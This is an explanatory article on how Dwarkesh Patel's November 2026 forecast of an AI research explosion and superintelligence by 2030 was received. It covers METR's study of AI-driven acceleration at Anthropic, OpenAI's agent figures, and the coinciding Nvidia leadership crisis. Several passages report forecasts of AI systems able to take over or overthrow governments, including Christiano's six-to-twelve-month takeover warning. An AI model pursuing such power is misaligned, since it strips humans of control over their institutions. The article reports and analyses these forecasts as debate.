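# Reception of Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 prediction of an AI research explosion

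## What Patel predicted and how his view had changed

Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster and writer who interviews the people building artificial intelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030 (Patel, 2026). Earlier that year, by his own account, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

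The essay appeared the day after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump restored him to the job before the end of the month (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). Chip shares were falling, and Thompson described a growing number of commentators asking whether the AI bubble had burst (2026, *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*). In an AI bubble, AI investment and share prices exceed what future earnings will justify.

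Patel started the *Dwarkesh Podcast* as an undergraduate studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He is also the author of *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, which he discussed in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, an interview from July 2025. He does not build models, and wrote "I'm not an AI researcher" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. The launch announcement of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate labour completely, lists Patel as an investor (reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*).

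In the November essay, Patel thanks three people for pairing with him through much of the research and writing. One of them, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. So where Patel and the *AI 2027* team agree, they did not reach their views entirely independently.

### The loop behind the forecast

The forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their more capable successors, and those successors speed it up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more or better research labour. This raises the total research effort, but how much depends on experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory can spend on testing research ideas. Extra ideas add little if the laboratory lacks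 the compute to test them. The increased effort then produces a more capable model, and the loop repeats.

Davidson asks whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. If it is, the result could be an AI research explosion, in which automated AI research packs many years of ordinary AI progress into about one. If it isn't, AI still helps with AI research, and progress may be a good deal faster than before, but each round of improvement adds less than the last and the acceleration fades. Davidson was responding to a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, not to Patel, whose essay came out a day later.

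People disagree about how much has to happen before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), reserves it for the point at which AI can build the next generation of AI without relying on human thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), doubts that there is any single such moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where the process has begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and every reason to expect further acceleration. A wider sense of the term includes AI that merely assists human researchers, which makes it possible to ask how fast the process is already going. The measure is the research speed-up, which is how much faster AI research goes with AI assistance than it would without it. A laboratory that does in one year what would have taken it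 two without AI has a speed-up of two. If a laboratory moves twice as fast as it did last year, its speed-up may be less than two, since more chips or staff could account for some of the difference.

### Two thresholds and two dates

Patel's nearer prediction covers only AI research. He wrote that AIs "as good as the best humans at AI research" are "only a couple of years away", and "possibly" no more than two months or so. From mid-November 2026, that means around the end of 2028, or early 2027 at the earliest.

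Patel's further prediction is that "soon thereafter (so by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year)" AIs will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", which is what he means by superintelligence in the essay. A system that outperformed every physicist and lawyer but was worse than good film editors would not qualify.

Patel attaches no probability to any of these dates in the passage. The words "possibly" and "plausibly" show that he takes the early dates seriously, but the date he commits to is in the subtitle, "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". His forecast could therefore still be right if human researchers are ahead at the end of 2027, but it would be in some doubt if they are still ahead at the end of 2028. "A couple of years" could mean 2029 but hardly later, because he expects a year of compressed progress between the two thresholds, and that year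 has to fit before 2030.

Much of this is lost when the claim is shortened. "AIs driving AI research", for example, is a weaker claim than the essay's, because an AI can drive a piece of research without being anywhere near as good at it as the best human. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, a figure from August that Patel cites. On a loose reading of "driving", then, AI was already driving more than a quarter of one laboratory's work three months before he wrote.

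The difference would matter at the end of 2028. If AIs by then ran nearly every experiment at the leading laboratories, but a few dozen people still chose the experiments, and chose better than any model could, someone who remembered the short version would count the forecast as a success. On Patel's wording it would be a miss, because the best humans would still be better at AI research. If AIs had instead caught up with those few dozen people but still couldn't edit a video to a professional's standard, someone who had read the forecast as one about office jobs would call it a failure. But Patel's shorter-term prediction would have come true, and the longer-term one would not yet be due.

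Some people accept part of Patel's picture and reject the rest. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, published a month before Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips, and that experiments will get far easier. He does not think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as execution gets easier. Some call this recursive self-improvement, but he prefers "parallelized, AI-assisted language modeling". Lambert could therefore accept that AIs will soon drive a lot of AI research and still reject Patel's forecast. After METR's report, Davidson moved strongly towards the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the view that an explosion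 will follow that automation.

The word "superintelligence" also has several meanings. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, avoids this ambiguity by naming its milestones separately. As Mowshowitz explains them, a Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research, while a Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. These correspond fairly closely to Patel's thresholds. In his notes to *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, Patel (2026) describes a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". This description concerns power, which an AI might acquire without being the best in every field. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel (2026) hosted and summarised two weeks after his essay, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about the odds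 that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil also expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does.

| Whose view | What the AI has to do | Date or odds |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Match the best humans at AI research | A couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | Match or beat the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
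| Mowshowitz | Fully automate AI research and development | Under 50% in 2027, though not far under |
| Kokotajlo | Surpass any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Surpass any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Be able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |

Mowshowitz is the only person in the table who was commenting on Patel's update, in a post that also covers several other people's updates. The rest were answering their own versions of the question. Erdil disagrees with Patel less than his 2040 date alone suggests. He gives a 20% chance that something close to Patel's superintelligence will arrive before 2029, and Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs a plan in either case.

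### The argument, premise by premise

Patel reaches his dates in five steps. He restated the later steps in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with his general manager, Max Farrens, published on 24 November.

1. AI already speeds up AI research. Patel begins here because he wants some evidence on the table before he gets to what he calls "more speculative arguments". He cites METR's report on Anthropic, along with figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own use of AI.

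2. Mathematics shows how fast well-scoped problems can fall. A problem is well-scoped if it is clear from the start what would count as solving it. Mathematics is also a verifiable domain, a field in which a proposed answer can be checked cheaply and reliably, as a formal proof can. Patel runs through the record year by year, from a model in 2023 that could not reliably add four-digit numbers to a system in 2026 that solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. What impresses him is how short the interval was between hopeless and superhuman.

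3. AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at. Patel accepts an observation by the philosopher Toby Ord, that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful new mathematical questions. He thinks the gap matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI laboratory mainly wants a recipe that trains a better model, and it will happily use one that nobody can explain. In his view a lot of such recipes are within reach of a system with great persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and he offers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a case in point.

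4. Automating AI research will compress years of progress into one. In the November conversation Patel put a size on this: as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so he is talking about roughly six years' worth.

5. The gains will spread to every field. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, Patel points out, and it proved just as good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for all sorts of other things. He concludes that a better way of learning, found by an AI that is good at little besides AI research, would improve AI at nearly everything.

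The resemblance between AI research and mathematics needs some filling in, because no laboratory can look up whether a model has become more intelligent in general. It has to use a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Patel's main example is pretraining loss. A base model, one that has so far learned only to predict text, reads a passage that was not in its training data and assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

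loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as *e* raised to the power of the loss. For that model it would be 10, the same as if the model were picking at random from ten equally likely tokens at every step. Patel calls this loss "extremely verifiable". He adds proxies that do not depend on any particular way of building AI, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

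The case for AIs that match the best AI researchers rests on the present speed-up, AI's record in mathematics and the similarity between mathematics and AI research. Reaching superintelligence by 2030 also requires progress to be compressed into a single year and ability to spread from AI research to other fields. Without that spread, an AI could keep getting better at AI research and never meet Patel's definition of superintelligence. His restatement also describes an intermediate stage that is easy to miss in the essay. He expects the systems at the end of the compressed year to be generally capable "in the way that humans are generally capable", and on course to overtake people at everything soon afterwards.

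### From continual learning to automated research

In spring 2025 Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*. He wrote in the notes to the episode, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that he "came in skeptical" but had learned a great deal by trying out his objections on them.

He set out his reasons in a June 2025 essay, which centres on continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it. Patel estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast by tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. These short, self-contained text tasks were among the work best suited to language models, but he rated the results five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the low rating. A human editor who does a mediocre job in the first week notices small things, works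 out what the audience likes and is much better after six months. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended.

Patel compared improving a model through prompts to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practicing. Patel thought no set of notes would ever be good enough. He also found further training on particular tasks unsatisfactory, because somebody would have to build a practice environment for each small part of an editor's job. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

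He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Patel described his uncertainty as very wide, and he called misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He also thought the chance of AGI in any given year would drop after 2030. Developers had been raising the computing power behind their leading models more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years, and he did not believe that chips, electricity or the economy could support that rate past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms. He wrote, "It's either this decade or bust", but conceded that "bust" was too strong.

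A month later, in the same Limitless interview, he did not seem to expect AGI any sooner. The show notes give his estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. This is hard to compare exactly with the bets because the notes don't define AGI, but it fits the view that advances that don't happen by the early 2030s may take a long time.

Patel's range had always included 2030, but he changed how likely he thought an early arrival was and how he expected it to happen. In 2025 he expected it to come through ordinary work. Somebody would solve continual learning, and companies would put copies of the model into every kind of job. The copies would pool what they learned, and the result might amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved the algorithm any further. He mentioned the possibility of models rapidly building smarter successors, but set it aside because his argument did not need it.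 By November 2026 his argument rested entirely on that possibility.

Patel was still raising his earlier doubts in mid-2026. He began an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, by asking whether AI's new proofs amounted to AGI. They went on to discuss why real-world tasks do not fit into the environments where developers train models.

By 11 September, Patel had come to treat the absence of superintelligence as the outcome that needed explaining. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) brought together John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. He opened by asking them to suppose that it was 2036 and superintelligence had not transformed the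 world, and to give the most likely technical reason, leaving aside wars and bans.

Those who answered did not dismiss the sceptical case. Millidge described a scenario, which he thought unlikely, in which models become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment but never generalise to the outside world, and continual learning remains unsolved. Schulman described a cycle in which each new model looks like AGI for a month or so and then starts to feel dumb. He said a researcher who uses a model is held back by whatever it does worst, so a model that writes vastly more code than a person does not make anybody a hundred times more productive. He also thought there might be more of these cycles to come than people expect. O'Neill thought the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might be far from the best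 learner that could run on a chip.

Six days later, Patel had the conversation that reads most like a first draft of the essay. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he spoke to an OpenAI researcher who works on getting many AI agents to cooperate. OpenAI had just announced that a system of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem in Patel's later list, producing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. "I am shocked by the scale of cognitive effort", Patel told Brown. He had worked out that one person thinking eight hours a day, five days a week, would need about 4,000 years to get through as much, a figure that assumes some 260 tokens a minute. He was surprised that so many agents could work at once without losing more to coordination, and Brown admitted that there was not yet very good science on how systems of that size behave. They then spent nearly twenty minutes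 on what progress in mathematics implied for recursive self-improvement.

In November, Patel said he had changed his mind over "the last three months", a period that includes both of these conversations. He credited debates on and off the podcast, and watching AI progress in verifiable domains. Mowshowitz listed Patel's change of mind among several that he grouped around METR's report of 5 November, and wrote that many of them felt like people making up for a failure to update earlier. That description only partly fits Patel's account, in which he had been changing his mind since August and had mostly done so by the time he learned of METR's findings.

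Patel still had a low opinion of what current models can do at work. A reader named Jim, who uses AI in his job and sees nothing like what the essay describes, asked whether Patel had a real job where he used it. Patel replied on 24 November that for a year and a half he had been among the main people arguing that models' poor learning abilities hold back their productivity. He still thought they were worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor". He had made the same complaint about video editing in June 2025, when he concluded that transformative AI would have to wait until someone worked out how models could learn like employees. He now expects automated AI researchers to close the gap, which he thinks they can do without first being able to edit video.

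He also now interprets delays in AI research differently. In the June 2025 essay he noted that about two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though the training method looks simple in hindsight. He took this as a sign that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. In the November 2026 essay he relays an argument from his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. This time he treats the delay as an easy advance that people missed and a tireless automated researcher would have found.

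## How the news placed the claim beside Nvidia's crisis

People had been arguing about an AI bubble for at least a year before Patel published his essay. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, the journalists Lee and Thompson (2026) recall writing a guide to the argument for Thanksgiving 2025, when everybody seemed to be having it.

In October 2026 much of the worry was about how AI companies pay for their chips. Franzen (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, explains the arrangement, often called circular financing. A chipmaker such as Nvidia invests in an AI company or supports its borrowing. The AI company spends the money on computing capacity, and the provider of that capacity buys the chipmaker's hardware. This speeds up data centre construction because a young company can get equipment before it earns enough to pay for it. But if the company gets into trouble, the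 chipmaker can lose both sales and its investment.

Reuters reported on 1 October that some lenders wanted stronger guarantees for deals that Nvidia supported because they doubted its chips would earn money for long enough to cover the loans. Nvidia replied that its outside financing partners independently check customers' commitments and expected cash flows. On 12 October the International Monetary Fund warned that such deals could spread financial stress from one company to another. It had reviewed 14 of them since 2023, involving a total of about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt.

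Nvidia's shares nevertheless reached a record that month. On 28 October the investor Mark Cuban warned of a bubble but admitted that he did not know when it might burst. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says 'We're in a Bubble'* (2026) lists heavy borrowing, speculative trading and rapid advances in AI among his reasons. On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a record one-day loss on the stock market.

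### Huang's resignation and return

On 8 November the *New York Times* reported that Huang had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. Beijing denies that she spied for it. Three days later the paper reported that, according to Nvidia employees, he had also had an affair with an executive who reported directly to him, and calls for him to resign grew louder (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO*).

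Some commentators had already connected the scandal to the AI bubble. On 10 November, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) wrote in *The Jensen Huang Debacle and the AI Bubble* that Nvidia's fall would be immensely bad for the AI industry and that a burst bubble would probably cause a significant recession.

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately. The board had accepted his resignation the day before and gave no reason for it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive.

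Reuters found investors wondering whether a successor would be as willing as Huang to finance the industry's expansion. Kress was at least familiar with such financing. Associated Press' *Who is Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO?* (2026) notes that she had been a key architect of Nvidia's financing deals with large customers, including Anthropic.

Huang was away for eleven days. In the second week he wrote online that he would be "honored" to return if Nvidia asked him, and the board answered that it did not intend to reinstate him. According to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), Trump administration officials then spent a weekend working out how to bring him back and assured the company, among other things, that the government had no national security concerns about his return.

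On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement. The board voted unanimously for it the next day (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), and Kress returned to her old job. Although the decision was formally the board's, Trump took credit for it, saying, "I believe my intervention was very important" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also wrote that the American economy needed Huang to lead the company. Congress continued several investigations into the affair and into the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

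### What the shares did

Nvidia's shares fell when trading opened on 12 November. The Associated Press put the drop at 14% and NBC News at 12%, but by midday the shares were down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Shares in Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom rose, which suggests investors were worried mainly about Nvidia and the companies that depend on it. If they had decided that AI would be less useful than they had hoped, they would have had a reason to sell AMD and Broadcom too.

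On 17 November Thompson reported that Nvidia's market value had dropped nearly 40% since October, and that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which he uses as a proxy for chip companies generally, had fallen about as far. He attributed the talk of a bubble to Huang's resignation, rising borrowing costs, signs of slower revenue growth at the leading AI laboratories, and fears that the 2026 election had strengthened politicians who oppose AI. He thought these problems were making one another worse. Huang had resigned only five days earlier, so his resignation can't explain the part of the fall that came before the scandal.

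Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, during Nvidia's crisis. The table shows Nvidia's share price from its October record to Huang's return.

| Date | Nvidia's share price | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October | $239.24 | Record high |
| 20 November, close | About $124 | 48% below the record |
| 23 November, open | $165.57 | 31% below the record |

Nvidia's shares reportedly opened 33% higher on Monday 23 November, moments after the company announced Huang's return, so they must have closed at about $124 on Friday 20 November. They had therefore kept falling after Thompson wrote. Even after Monday's jump, someone who had bought at the October record would still have lost almost a third of their investment.

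### Who covered the essay

News organisations covered the resignation heavily. The Associated Press alone published a news story, an explainer and a profile of Kress on the day Nvidia announced it. On NPR the next morning, Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Jensen Huang is out. An AI expert explains what his exit means*, asked Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, to explain what was at stake.

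Patel's essay came out that same day, 13 November, and few news organisations seem to have reported it. The journalist Brian Buntz covered it in an article that the news app NewsBreak carried, setting Patel's claim against the talk of a bubble and Huang's departure. Buntz writes for the trade publication *R&D World*. His article there, *Twist CEO sees potential for triple-digit AI order growth* (Buntz, 2026), covered a maker of synthetic DNA with fast-growing sales for AI drug discovery.

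Most discussion of the essay took place in newsletters and online comments. Patel could reach his large audience without a newspaper. He published the essay on Substack and released a recording of himself reading it, more than 44 minutes long, on YouTube, Spotify and Apple Podcasts. By 24 November he had collected enough objections to fill a second video, which he opened by admitting that superintelligence by 2030 was "a wild claim" and that lots of people had understandably objected. The first objection he addressed came from the comments under the essay.

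Mowshowitz published the fullest outside commentary on 18 November, in a round-up of changed forecasts. He singled out an update from the AI Futures Project and three days of talks by Paul Christiano as prominent reactions to METR's report. He gave Patel's essay a later section, before the section on the many people who remained sceptical.

Mowshowitz headed that section "Dwarkesh Patel Now Expects Superintelligence by 2030". The heading is accurate and follows Patel's own subtitle, but it omits his nearer forecast about AI research, so someone who read only the heading would have nothing to check until the end of the decade.

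Lee and Thompson, writing on 23 November about the wider debate, asked whether recursive self-improvement was coming in 2027. They defined it as the point beyond which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. Patel's forecast differs from this in two ways. His first threshold is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which could be reached while people still chose the AI's projects and approved its results. Also, 2027 is the early end of his range, so a reader who took Lee and Thompson's question as a summary of his forecast might judge the forecast wrong too soon.

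Mowshowitz and the people who commented on the essay were responding to Patel. Cuban, Torres and Franzen had all given their views before he published it. Thompson's article and Zitron's *The NVIDIA Bubble* (2026), both published on 17 November, came after the essay, but both were about Nvidia and the market. Zitron sells a weekly newsletter about the finances of the AI bubble and had been writing about the bubble for months. An article that sets Patel against "bubble talk" can therefore give the impression of a debate, although most of the people on the bubble side were discussing something else.

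### Two events a day apart

Readers who see Patel's forecast next to the news about Nvidia will be tempted to treat each as evidence about the other. Patel, a podcaster, was predicting superintelligence by 2030 when the best-known executive in AI had just lost his job and Nvidia's shares were falling. That timing can make Patel look out of touch, or as if he were trying to keep people's spirits up. Someone who already agreed with him might conclude instead that investors were selling because they didn't understand what was coming.

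Whether the resignation should change anybody's mind depends on how likely it was if the forecast is right, compared with how likely it was if the forecast is wrong. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the news = odds before the news × P(resignation, if the forecast is right) / P(resignation, if the forecast is wrong)

Suppose a reader gives the forecast a one in five chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If Huang was equally likely to resign whether the forecast is right or wrong, his resignation leaves those odds unchanged. For the news to cut the reader's estimate to one in nine, or odds of 1 to 8, his resignation would have to be twice as likely if the forecast is wrong as if it is right.

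It is hard to see why the crisis would bear on Patel's prediction. The reported causes were two affairs and a suspicion of espionage, which would have damaged Huang just as much if AI were decades away from matching the best human researchers. The suspicion of espionage is at most weak support for Patel. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to approach the head of Nvidia if AI chips are important, but the chips would be worth spying on even if AI progressed much more slowly than Patel predicts.

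Huang's departure was no better a reason to think superintelligence less likely on 12 November than his return was to think it more likely again on 23 November. Anyone who drew the first inference should also have drawn the second, which looks silly.

The essay was also not a reaction to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Patel had been changing his mind since August, and he researched and wrote the piece with three other people. They are very unlikely to have produced a 44-minute argument overnight in response to the news. He could have published much the same text a week earlier or later, when it would have appeared beside news of METR's report or Anthropic's share offering.

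Investors care about what AI will be able to do, but share prices also reflect many other things. Nvidia's jump of a third on 23 November followed an announcement about who would run the company and the government's assurance that it was content with the choice. If such news can move the price that far in a morning, the price is a poor guide to how soon AI will automate research.

The markets could be relevant to Patel's forecast for two reasons that don't depend on what happened to Huang. The decline across the chip industry could be evidence about AI more generally, and a long shortage of money could slow the research by leaving laboratories with fewer chips for experiments.

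Someone could also believe in both the forecast and the bubble. Cuban was worried partly because AI was improving so fast, and he warned that data centres might not need the vast resources companies were committing to them. Thompson asked whether AGI could end up hurting Nvidia, the company that made it possible. If automated researchers found ways to get the same results from far fewer chips, Patel could be right and Nvidia's shareholders could still lose money. Selling Nvidia shares in November therefore didn't necessarily mean that an investor doubted his forecast.

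The forecast reads differently again in Mowshowitz's post, where it appears near Christiano's warning that AIs could take over within six to twelve months and his call for a pause. Beside them, Patel's date of 2030 looks rather cautious. Mowshowitz had a better reason than timing to group them, because Patel uses METR's report as part of his evidence.

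## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Patel's most important evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out eight days before his essay. METR's early 2025 experiment on a related question had a very different result. Software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI was probably helping developers more, but it called the data from its follow-up study very weak evidence of how much, because it had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

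At Anthropic, METR instead looked at how fast the company's models were improving, and then at how much of any change was due to AI.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Patel describes this as three months inside the company, though it was closer to eleven weeks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

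METR's main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the higher figure could be closer to the truth. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,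 but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks data on unreleased internal models rule this out, but outsiders cannot test those models.

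METR's conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. In their Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work and mention disagreements within METR's team.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, though thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

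These figures give a rough estimate of how much AI has sped up research. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The speed-up is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. Keeping the 80% and using METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives a range from about 1.2 to 2.1. These estimates are a little low if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the old pace would include some of its help.

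Even 1.7 is more than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought anyone who was should ask why they had discounted what people inside the laboratories had been telling them.

A laboratory can work 1.7 times as fast even if its AI is far worse than its best researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. METR's findings therefore support Patel's claim that AI is already speeding up research, but they are much weaker evidence that his first threshold is months away.

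### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. This fits Patel's dates well, but it assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, and laboratories presumably hand over the easier work first. The share also doesn't measure how well Claude does the work compared with the best person at the company.

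Patel writes that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top figure had reached $23,000 a day by November. OpenAI would be unlikely to let its staff use that much computing power if the agents were useless. But spending doesn't measure how much useful work the agents produce, since someone who runs ten agents and throws away nine of the results spends as much as someone who keeps all ten.

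OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post from which Patel took those figures, says the company expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics because research has many potential bottlenecks. It adds that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also announced in the post that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. That is within Patel's "couple of years", but OpenAI envisions a system working under human supervision, and the post does not specify that it must match the best people.

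Five days after Patel's essay, OpenAI published a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its agents speed up research and where their performance remains uneven. Udinmwen reports that the agents were completing 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that the 46% covers delegated tasks. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they think an agent might complete, so the success rate across all their work of that length would probably be lower.

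The agents failed at more than half of the jobs that take an afternoon. A first-rate researcher would fail at fewer, so on this measure the agents are clearly below Patel's threshold, although OpenAI had reported in September that they were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. An agent can fail at many of these shorter jobs and still be an "intern" capable of several days' work, since it only has to succeed at some of the long ones.

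Agents did badly when they had to plan a whole study themselves. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which models received research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The models could handle the engineering, but they kept pursuing obviously fruitless paths and made poor use of feedback. They also had to decide what evidence would settle a question. A researcher who delegates a task has usually done that already, and has also decided that the task is worth doing. An agent could therefore become reliable at delegated tasks and still be a poor independent researcher.

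### How much research work a doubling takes

Some people think METR's figure understates AI's contribution. The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that AI assistance adds research work but doesn't by itself supply chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. For overall progress to double, research work must therefore have sped up by far more than double. Linch compares this to Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built an atomic bomb in half the time. The post appeared six days after Patel's essay but is about METR's report.

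A simple formula shows how big the difference could be:

rate of progress = *k* × (research effort × experimental compute)^0.5

Here *k* is a constant, and research effort is the combined work of people and AIs. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. It makes effort and compute equally important and means that doubling both doubles the rate of progress. If compute stays fixed, doubling effort multiplies the rate by only the square root of two, or about 1.4, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

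The table applies the formula to METR's range. The last column shows the result if the laboratory increases its experimental compute by the same factor as its research effort.

| Rate of progress compared with before | Effort needed if compute is fixed | Effort needed if compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
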